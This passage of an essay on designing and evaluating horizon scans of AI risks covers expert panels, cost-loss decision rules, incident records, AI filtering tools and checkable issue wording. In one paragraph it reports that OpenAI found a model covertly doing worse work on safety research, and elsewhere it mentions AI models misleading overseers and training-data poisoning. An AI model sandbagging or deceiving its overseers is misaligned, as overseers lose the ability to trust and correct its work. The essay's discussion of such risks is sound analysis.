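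The latest public evidence had been less alarming. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. A panel that met in the autumn could reasonably have concluded that AI was getting better at breaking cryptography but did not yet threaten the systems people rely on. That conclusion may already have been out of date, but outsiders can't check without the discovery dates.

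Outsiders also had trouble interpreting the first official warning. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to papers Anthropic had released that week, which weaken the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Three days later, the companies said that the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to those papers and did not affect the new standards. In the meantime, a reader could easily have come to doubt the standards the agency wanted people to adopt.

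Inviting company staff onto a panel would solve only part of this. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement can give an issue a high score but can't explain why, and one high score hardly changes a median.

However, a scan could have listed cryptography without secret information. Governments were already planning to replace older methods because of quantum computers, and an executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the American federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Outsiders didn't know how soon AI would find weaknesses, or in which systems. Secrecy would therefore have harmed a scan's timing and detail more than its choice of topic. It may do more damage in other cases, since nobody can count findings that companies never disclose.

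### Two arguments about expert judgement

One argument for giving AI scans weight is that expert panels have done better than chance. Nine of the top ten species arrived in Britain, and the technologies flagged by the UK health centre were more than twice as likely as average to have the impact in question. A likelihood ratio helps to apply the health result elsewhere:

Likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.71 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 2.6

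A warning multiplies the odds by this number. Suppose a reader gives a risk a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If a panel as skilled as the UK centre then flags it, the probability should rise to about 23%. A risk that started at 1% should rise to just under 3%. So a warning deserves some weight, but it can't make an unlikely risk probable.

Beating chance is also a weak test. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, individual forecasters did not beat simple rules. Someone who follows AI closely may already know most of what the panel knows, and if so, the panel's warning should change their estimate less.

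Sceptics can argue that success in predicting the arrival of species already near the border is weak evidence that experts can predict unprecedented events. The British results support this argument. According to Peyton and colleagues, all of the 31 arrivals except the brown marmorated stink bug had been recorded in Britain or a nearby country before 2013. One case is too few to show how well the panel could anticipate species from further away.

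Peyton and colleagues also mention species that arrived after scans elsewhere had listed them, including at least four in Cyprus, two in Ireland and two in Italy. They present these as signs that the method works, but they don't say how many listed species failed to arrive, so we can't calculate a hit rate from these examples. At least one of the species was already nearby. The quagga mussel had reached Britain years before anyone reported it in Ireland.

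But many AI risks also have precedents. Some are old crimes that AI makes cheaper to commit, and others are attacks, such as poisoning training data, that have already worked in experiments. The record of past scans is fairly relevant to these risks, but it has little bearing on an unprecedented catastrophe. Sceptics can't use it to dismiss warnings of one either, because the lack of a successful test doesn't show that the experts are wrong.

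It helps to sort a list by whether each item has already happened somewhere, has happened only in experiments, or rests on argument alone. For items in the last group, readers learn more from the panel's reasons than from its score.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A risk can be worth acting on even if it probably won't happen. A precaution that would prevent the whole loss is worth taking if its cost is lower than the probability of harm times the loss:

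C < p × L

The rule is well established in weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits it to Thompson in 1952. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. Running to the flock costs the villagers $60 in lost work, while staying at home when there is a wolf costs them $600 in lost sheep. So they should respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten alarms could be false.

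Most precautions prevent only part of a loss. If *e* is the share prevented, the rule becomes C < p × e × L.

Suppose a bank reads that criminals may use AI agents to take over its customers' accounts, which would cost it $100 million. The bank has no better estimate, so it starts from the UK health centre's 14%. The costs and effects in the table are invented for illustration.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Expected saving at 14% | Worth taking above |
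|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for early signs | $0.5 million | 10% | $1.4 million | 5% |
| Check large transfers twice | $4 million | 50% | $7 million | 8% |
| Ban online transfers to new recipients | $40 million | 100% | $14 million | 40% |
| The same ban, if it only half works | $40 million | 50% | $7 million | 80% |

At 14%, monitoring and double checks are worth their cost but the ban is not. Simpson and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 30% for that estimate. Monitoring is worth its cost across the whole range and the ban never is, so the bank can decide on both without a better estimate. Only the decision on double checks depends on the estimate, because they would not be worth their cost at 6%.

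Monitoring can also show when a ban has become worthwhile. Suppose it would raise an alarm in 80% of cases where the attacks are coming and 10% of cases where they aren't. After an alarm, the probability of attacks would rise from 14% to 57%, well above the 40% at which a fully effective ban becomes worthwhile. Compared with doing nothing, banning only after an alarm would leave the bank about $2.8 million better off on average, while an immediate ban would leave it $26 million worse off.

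This plan works only if there is still time to act after the alarm. If the ban came so late that it prevented only half the loss, it would save an expected $28 million but cost $40 million. For a fast-moving AI risk, monitoring is of little use unless the bank has already prepared its response.

### Extreme losses

*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) points out that extreme events generally do more damage than preventive action costs, so a low probability is enough to justify acting. If the bank's loss were $10 billion instead of $100 million, even the half-effective ban would be worthwhile above a probability of 0.8%.

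Jones applies similar reasoning to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Jones estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though that was not necessarily the right amount.

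The 5% figure depends on how well the spending works. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, about 0.5% of GDP a year would be justified. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that "pragmatic" measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%, a reduction of nearly half. But the survey did not specify the measures, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

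The probability matters just as much. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms because the two agree within a factor of ten. That is a wide margin for a spending decision, since lowering a probability from 10% to 1% cuts the justified spending by 90%.

Governments also can't judge each catastrophe separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that even if every precaution is worth its cost on its own, society should not necessarily take them all. For example, if each of the 18 risks in the Delphi study seemed to justify spending 5% of GDP, the total would be 90%.

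False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. Roulston and Smith model a public that responds more often when warnings are more reliable. In the simplest version of their model, with a very cheap precaution, it is best to warn only when the probability reaches about 58%, although under the basic rule it would be worth acting at almost any probability. Organisations can avoid much of this problem by responding to weakly supported items with measures that don't involve the public, such as monitoring.

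### Risks that are missing from the list

It is mildly reassuring if a panel considered a risk and rejected it. If the panel was as accurate as the UK centre, its rejection multiplies the odds of the risk by about 0.4, which would lower a reader's estimate from 10% to about 4%.

But panels seldom publish the risks they rejected. If there is only a 50% chance that the panel considered the risk, its absence from the list should lower the 10% estimate to just under 8%. If the panel excluded the risk as too familiar, outside the scope or too far in the future, the estimate should stay at 10%.

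A low rank can also be misleading. Saeri and colleagues warn that the low ratings for risks to the welfare of AI systems do not mean the experts considered these risks unimportant, because the harm scale was not designed for them. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity, but 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. A reader who looked only at the severity ranking might drop a risk that many experts worry about.

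### Agreement between panels

If two independent panels, each as accurate as the UK health centre, flagged the same risk, each flag would multiply the odds by 2.6, raising a 10% estimate to more than 40%. If the second panel had copied the first, the estimate should rise only to 23%.

Most AI panels are somewhere in between. The 24 categories in the Delphi study came from 74 earlier frameworks, so finding the same risk in one of those frameworks adds almost no evidence. The organisers recruited some experts by asking participants to nominate colleagues. The experts also saw each other's ratings and reasons between rounds, so the final answers are not 272 independent opinions.

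Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra panels. If *n* panels are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With ten panels and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 1.8. Adding 90 more panels of the same kind would raise it only to about 2.

Agreement counts for more when the evidence comes from different places, such as an insurer's claims and a laboratory's experiments. The cryptography findings are a fairly good example, because two competing companies separately found weaknesses using their own models. However, they did not say in their statement whether they found the same weaknesses.

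## How to run a scan of AI risks

Old scans are often hard to judge because the organisers did not write down at the start what would count as success. Anyone planning a new scan can easily avoid this. The table gives a reasonable choice for each step of an AI scan and the support for it.

| Step | Suggested choice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and user | Name a decision and the person who will make it | Case studies |
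| Panel | Mix AI specialists with people who see harm early | Judgement |
| Sources | Combine personal contacts, incident records and automated searches | Judgement, plus tests of search tools |
| Wording | Describe one mechanism, with a deadline and a resolution criterion | Evidence: reviewers could not score many vague forecasts |
| Scoring | Score likelihood, severity and novelty separately | Judgement |
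| Discussion | Score in private before and after it | Some evidence from forecasting |
| Output | Publish two lists and the spread of opinion | Judgement |
| Follow-up | Appoint outside judges and keep the rejected items | Evidence: most past scans lack a comparison group |

### Purpose and user

Organisers can design a scan for a general audience or for one decision-maker. A general scan is less likely to leave out a danger because it falls outside one person's job, but a scan for a named user is more likely to affect a decision. Reviews of British and Australasian government scans found that the results fitted poorly with how departments worked. The reviews were not controlled tests, but the problem is common enough to plan for. A bank might start by writing down who will use the scan and how, in a sentence such as "In March, the head of fraud prevention will use this list to choose three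 new controls."

The length of the list should also depend on how many items its user can act on. A team that can easily look into 40 items should accept many false alarms to avoid missing a risk, but a minister who can raise only three subjects with other governments needs a short list with few false alarms.

Organisers should state what they have left out, especially if the scope has changed since the last edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues explain the change and point to a United Nations panel that considers the broader concerns. Without the explanation, a reader who compared the contents pages might conclude that bias had become less of a problem.

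### The panel

Specialists know most about a risk, but they may also worry about it more than other people do. In the 2025 Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of the 272 experts rated each one. The researchers acknowledge that this restriction may have raised the estimates. To measure the effect, organisers could ask a random tenth of the panel to also rate risks outside their fields.

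People who are worried about AI may also be more likely to take part. Saeri and colleagues tracked 826 invitations, of which 163 (20%) led to a completed survey, and other experts volunteered through a public form. Organisers could put one question to everyone who declines, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2030. If those who decline give much lower answers than participants, organisers should report the difference.

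The older AI lists gave little warning of harm from ordinary products, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Teachers, nurses, insurers and fraud investigators may notice such harm before AI researchers do, so it makes sense to include them in a scan. Nobody has tested whether this makes a list more accurate.

### Confidential input from company staff

AI companies sometimes learn of a danger months before outsiders, as the cryptography findings of December 2026 suggest, but they also have a commercial interest in which risks a scan lists. Bengio and colleagues handle this by inviting companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to review a draft while independent writers keep control of the text. A scan can similarly take proposals from company staff without giving them a vote.

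However, reviewing a public draft doesn't help with secrets. Neither does the Chatham House Rule, which some expert groups use, because it lets participants repeat what they hear as long as they don't reveal who said it.

An intermediary would work better, such as a government AI institute whose staff have security clearance. A company would send the institute the evidence, and the institute would write a general entry for the panel, for example "AI may weaken older cryptography sooner than governments have planned for". The institute would also keep a dated copy of the evidence so reviewers could later check how long the company had known.

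The company would have to cooperate, so this would not expose a danger it wanted to hide. The panel would also have to trust the institute's summary without seeing the evidence. Organisers should mark entries based on these summaries and say how many companies contributed.

### Incident records

Records of AI incidents can add cases that nobody on the panel has heard of. Experts suggested using OECD data on AI incidents as an early indicator of trends, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025).

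The number of recorded incidents is a poor measure of harm because it also rises when journalists give incidents more attention. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated scams and intimate images are well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe they are. Private harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, may not appear in the records.

The first few incidents of an unfamiliar type are more useful to a horizon scan than the largest category of incidents. An analyst could give the panel a list of every incident type that first appeared in the past six months. The list should supplement the panel's own suggestions, because incident records can't reveal a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident.

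### AI tools for searching and filtering

*AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum and OECD, 2025) reports a global survey in which most foresight practitioners were using AI to support their research. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes one use at the UK Health Security Agency. In 2018 a team there spent half of each day searching nearly a hundred internet sources for rumours of disease. The agency has since used language models to remove duplicate news reports and summarise the disease or symptom, place and time in each report.

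*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the best figures on how much work tools for collecting and sorting sources save. The team built two. SCANAR collects up to 100 Google News articles for each search query and removes duplicates. AIDOC starts from a few records that an analyst has marked as relevant and moves similar ones to the top of the list. As the analyst reads those and marks more, AIDOC re-sorts the rest.

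The team simulated this on records from 12 completed health scans and measured how much reading an analyst could skip while still finding 95% of the relevant records. With help from a large language model, AIDOC saved 39% on average compared with reading in random order. On four sets of articles from systematic reviews, it saved about 81%. (These averages come from the study's results for each set. Its headline figure of about 65% appears to use a more generous measure.)

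Analysts can't get the full saving in a live scan, because they don't know when they have found 95%. Schmidt and colleagues added a statistical rule for deciding when it is probably safe to stop. With that rule, the average saving across all 16 sets fell to about 20%.

The tools performed worst on the kind of material that matters in a horizon scan. On news about quantum technology in health care, vague articles about distant possibilities caused most of the errors. When the team stopped counting those articles as relevant, the saving rose from 29% to 50%. On trial records about rare and repurposed medicines, AIDOC did no better than random order, because the analysts had relied on information missing from the records. Many of the most serious AI risks are also distant and poorly documented, so a filter could easily rank them last.

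These tests also measure only whether a tool finds what one analyst would have chosen, not whether those items turned out to be important. To measure that, somebody would have to run the tools on news from, say, 2018 and check whether they picked out the developments that mattered by 2026.

SCANAR stores every article it retrieves. Previously, analysts catalogued only the ones they judged relevant. If a scan misses something, the team can now check whether the search retrieved an article about it.

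Chatbots are a doubtful substitute for an expert panel. In 2023, Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot how a group of experts would vote on the cause of future pandemics. Copilot gave bacteria a substantial minority of the votes, while the real panel of Brazilian experts overwhelmingly chose viruses. Today's models are far more capable, and nobody knows which answer is right, but a simulated vote is no evidence of what experts think. It is more useful for prompting discussion, for instance about why the panel was so sure.

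### Issues written by AI

While preparing for their September 2025 workshop, Sutherland and colleagues found that someone had used generative AI to prepare two of the 96 issues submitted for the 2026 conservation scan. Neither made the final 15 after stricter examination, but this is weak evidence that they were poor. If both were among the 35 issues at the workshop, a random choice of 15 would have left both out about a third of the time, even without the extra scrutiny.

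Asking contributors which AI tool they used and requiring a source that the organisers can check is more practical than banning AI-written issues. A ban would be hard to enforce and could exclude good ideas. Disclosure also helps organisers count support. Five similar submissions normally suggest that five people noticed the same development, but they may amount to only one suggestion if all five people asked the same chatbot.

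Organisers who use AI models to help with a scan of AI risks have an extra reason to be cautious, because those models may be among the scan's subjects. OpenAI found that one of its models covertly did worse work on safety research. Nobody has shown that a model distorts horizon scans, but organisers can guard against this by using models from at least two companies and having a person read a random sample of the rejected records.

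### From "AI manipulation" to an issue that someone can check

Current lists describe manipulation broadly. OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* puts it in one entry with disinformation, fraud and harm to democracy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the Delphi study, has one category for fraud and targeted manipulation and another for influence at scale. Almost any scandal involving a chatbot would fit one of these entries, so a reviewer could hardly ever mark an entry wrong.

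The first step is to split "AI manipulation" by who is manipulating whom. It could mean a criminal deceiving a victim, a campaign secretly influencing voters, a company steering its customers, or an AI model misleading the people who oversee it. These have different early signs, and different organisations would respond to them. The table gives a full entry for the company case, with numbers invented for illustration.

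| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Issue | A popular chatbot favours certain products for payment without telling its users |
| Mechanism | The chatbot's owner earns commission and trains or instructs it to recommend its partners' products. Users take this for neutral advice and buy worse or more expensive goods |
| Time window | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 |
| Resolution criterion | A regulator or court in the UK, the EU or the US publishes a finding, or the owner admits, that a chatbot with at least 10 million monthly users did this for at least 30 days within the window |
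| Probability | 10% that the criterion is met; 50% that the practice occurs |
| Early sign | In a monthly test with 200 shopping questions, a partner's share of recommendations rises by 10 percentage points within three months of a deal |
| Who responds | The UK's Competition and Markets Authority asks the owner for its payment records and the chatbot's instructions |

A hidden practice is more likely to occur than to be confirmed by a deadline, because it can go unnoticed and official decisions take time. Suppose the panel puts the chance that the practice occurs at 50%. If it occurs, there is a 50% chance that somebody discovers it, and if somebody does, there is a 40% chance of a finding or an admission before the deadline. The chance of confirmation by the deadline is then 10%. A reader who saw only the 10% would underestimate the problem, much as a forecast about prize rules made AI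 look far from solving famous mathematical problems.

A criterion that is easier to meet, such as a newspaper allegation, would produce more hits but also more disputes. Ideally, outsiders can check whether the criterion has been met, and the company has no say in setting it. In the OECD's survey on thresholds for advanced AI, participants also wanted external verification and thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

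Researchers should test the early sign separately before anyone relies on it. With 200 questions, a particular company's share would rarely rise by 10 percentage points by chance. But if researchers followed dozens of companies every month, they would get some false alarms, so they should repeat the test with new questions before contacting the regulator.

The organisers should also ask the regulator in advance whether it would act on such a sign. The British response to yellow-legged hornets worked partly because officials had a reporting system and trained teams in place. An entry that ends with "policymakers should pay attention" doesn't assign anyone a specific task.

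The entry does not include an estimate of how much money customers would lose. The panel could answer a separate question on whether a regulator will order refunds of at least £10 million by the end of 2029. A reviewer could then report whether the panel was right about the practice and, separately, whether it was right about the harm.

Detailed entries take time to write, and a narrow entry can miss a closely related danger. A panel can address both problems by writing full entries only for the final 10 or 15 issues and keeping the broad heading above them. The evidence shows that precise entries are easier to score, but not that writing them helps panels choose better issues.

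### Scoring, and places for severe risks

A single score for importance is quick, but it hides the reasons for a ranking. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures rated 131 possible risks, benefits and solutions from 0 to 10, according to a summary of a September 2023 meeting (OECD, 2024). The experts gave one score for how much governments could do and another for importance, which combined the size of an impact with its probability. An 8 for importance could therefore mean a likely moderate harm or an unlikely disaster.

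Separate scores for likelihood, severity and novelty would fix this, but they take longer, and some of the OECD experts found their survey too long. A panel could give each issue on the full list a single score, then use the three separate scores only for the 30 or 40 issues that reach the discussion.

The organisers can then publish two lists, one of little-known dangers and one of well-known dangers that are still serious, so that readers don't assume a danger is minor because it is well known. The second list should be short and include what has changed since the last scan, or it will repeat what readers already know.

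Low-probability disasters need to be assessed separately because ordinary scoring ranks them too low. A 1% chance of a million deaths means 10,000 deaths on average, while a 50% chance of 1,000 deaths means 500. But if likelihood and severity are each scored from 1 to 5, the first risk might get 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and the second might get 4 and 2. Multiplying the scores gives 5 for the first and 8 for the second, so the much smaller risk ranks higher.

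A scan could reserve three of its 15 places for severe risks, however unlikely. Speculative entries could displace better-supported ones, so each reserved entry should set out the steps that lead to the disaster and have support from at least a quarter of the panel. This proposal is based on judgement, since nobody has shown that reserving places catches more disasters. The 2020 bioengineering scan included a small experiment with a similar aim, using secret devil's advocates, but the result was inconclusive.

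The severity scale also needs testing. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but a trial showed that some AI risks already cost more than that each year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the upper limit of the level below at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. Organisers can find such gaps by asking a few people to place past disasters on the scale.

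### Discussion and disagreement

Private scoring before and after discussion is well established, but small details can affect the result. Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers at the start of the next round. This saves time but makes it easy to leave an answer unchanged, so scores may stay the same partly because keeping them is easier than reconsidering them. To test this, organisers could give half the panel blank forms and compare how much each half changes its scores.

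Reports of consensus also need care. Saeri and colleagues counted experts as agreeing on a rating of who is vulnerable to a risk only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. By this standard, the experts agreed on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

The rule explains part of that difference. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the panel is already close to the required 60%. A median of 3 is possible with far fewer 3s. The panel may well have been surer about extreme cases, but the rule exaggerates the difference.

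Publishing the full spread of answers is safer. A member of the OECD's expert group suggested this as a way to handle disagreement, and the group's survey had already measured how much opinions varied on each item. If opinion splits into two camps, readers also need each camp's reasons.

### Publishing the scan and keeping the rejects

Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues' 2026 prototype for reporting health scans is a good starting point for an AI scan. It has 35 items, 28 of them mandatory. Scan teams have to describe how they searched and selected items, name any AI tool they used for searching, and say whether they registered a protocol in advance. If a client's need for confidentiality rules out a public protocol, organisers could lodge a sealed copy with a third party and release it after the deadline.

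The prototype checklist has two weaknesses that make a scan harder to check later. It makes a list of rejected technologies optional, and only 9% of the centre's own reports had one. It also has no item for when, how or by whom the results will be evaluated. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues plan to ask outside experts to review the checklist in a Delphi study, which would be a good opportunity to require the list and add an item on evaluation.

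An archive of rejected items is probably the most useful addition, because it provides the comparison group that most exploratory scans lack and helps reviewers count misses. For each item, the organisers should keep the original text, the date, the scores and the reason for dropping it.

Suppose a panel lists 15 issues and rejects 80. Two years later, 6 of the 15 have happened (40%) and so have 16 of the 80 (20%). The listed issues happened at twice the rate of the rejected ones. Nobody could have known this from the published list alone. Judges should assess whether each of the 95 issues has happened without knowing which ones the panel chose.

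Contributors may not want their weakest ideas published, and a rejected item may contain sensitive details. The organisers can remove names and publish the archive only when the first evaluation is due. Storage costs almost nothing, so the main expense is the judges' time.

### How often to repeat it

AI changes fast enough to justify repeating a scan more than once a year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By May, METR's figure for a new model was about six times that, though the two measures may not be exactly comparable.

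Frequent scans tire experts, and small changes in opinion can look like news. A full scan once a year, with a check of the early signs every three months, would be a reasonable compromise. If a sign passes its threshold, the organisers can reconvene the few people who know that issue. Nobody has compared different intervals, so this schedule is a judgement based on the speed of AI progress.

Some questions should stay the same in every scan, and some of the same people should answer them. Otherwise, a change in the results could come from new wording or new participants. The organisers should appoint outside judges before publishing the first scan, and the judges should evaluate it after one, two and five years.

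### Do current exercises plan to score themselves?

None of the three exercises in the table describes such a plan in its account of its methods or next steps.

| | Bengio and colleagues | OECD | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Review of research by a writing team of over 30 | Ten priority risks, based on research and an expert survey | Delphi study of 24 risk categories |
| Time window | AI capabilities up to 2030 | 10 to 20 years, for what governments could do | September 2025 to September 2030 |
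| Probabilities | Some forecasts from outside groups | Combined with impact in one score | Yes, for five levels of harm |
| Follow-up | Second edition lists recent developments | Scenarios and studies of particular subjects | Suggests repeating the survey |

Bengio and colleagues come closest to following most of the design steps for purpose and review. They say who their readers are, explain their scope, and take comments from governments, companies and civil society. A hit rate would make little sense for their report because it isn't meant to be a ranked scan, but they could still test it. The new edition opens with developments since the first one, such as more evidence of AI being used in real cyberattacks. The next could also mark which of the previous edition's main statements had held up.

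The OECD's work would be easier to score. Its expert group had listed 38 risks by its fifth meeting, and it prioritised ten of them (OECD, 2024). If the survey scores still exist, a reviewer could track the other 28 as a comparison group. Someone would first need to write resolution criteria for each risk, and should do so without looking at recent events.

Some of the OECD experts asked for a repeat survey to see whether members had changed their minds, and the OECD said it would consider one. This would be useful, but it would measure only opinion, and experts could all become more worried about a risk that never materialises. Members also noticed that the original survey contained little about the speed of AI progress and seemed to favour familiar subjects. In response, the OECD planned forecasting work on time horizons.

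Saeri and colleagues provide the most to score, because they collected probabilities with a deadline and published their data. If each of 18 risks has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the expected number of catastrophes is at least 1.8, counting an event once for every category it fits. If none occurs, the estimates were probably too high, but the evidence would be weak, because even 18 unrelated risks at exactly 10% would produce no catastrophes about 15% of the time. That chance would be higher if the risks are related, as they likely are.

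The forecasts are also hard to score because the experts gave separate probabilities for a world with "pragmatic" precautions and a world without them, and the survey did not specify the precautions. If governments pass some new rules and companies ignore half of them, a reviewer in 2030 won't know which forecast to use. The organisers could still fix this by publishing a rule now for choosing between the forecasts, along with criteria for attributing a catastrophe to AI and the names of the people who will apply them.
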